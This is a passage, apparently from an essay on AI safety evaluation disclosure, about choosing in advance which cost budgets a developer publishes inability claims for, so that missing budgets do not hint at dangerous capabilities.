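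This still reveals something, because if a developer publishes inability claims for $100 and $1,000 but none for $10,000, readers may guess that the model succeeded at $10,000. The developer can make that guess less reliable by choosing which budgets to publish before the tests, based on the actors in the threat model, and by publishing the same budgets for every model. If a claim fails at one of those budgets, the developer can state in the public version that it relies on safeguards there instead of inability. Readers would learn that the model may be capable of the task at that budget, but not how to do the task or what the cheapest method costs.
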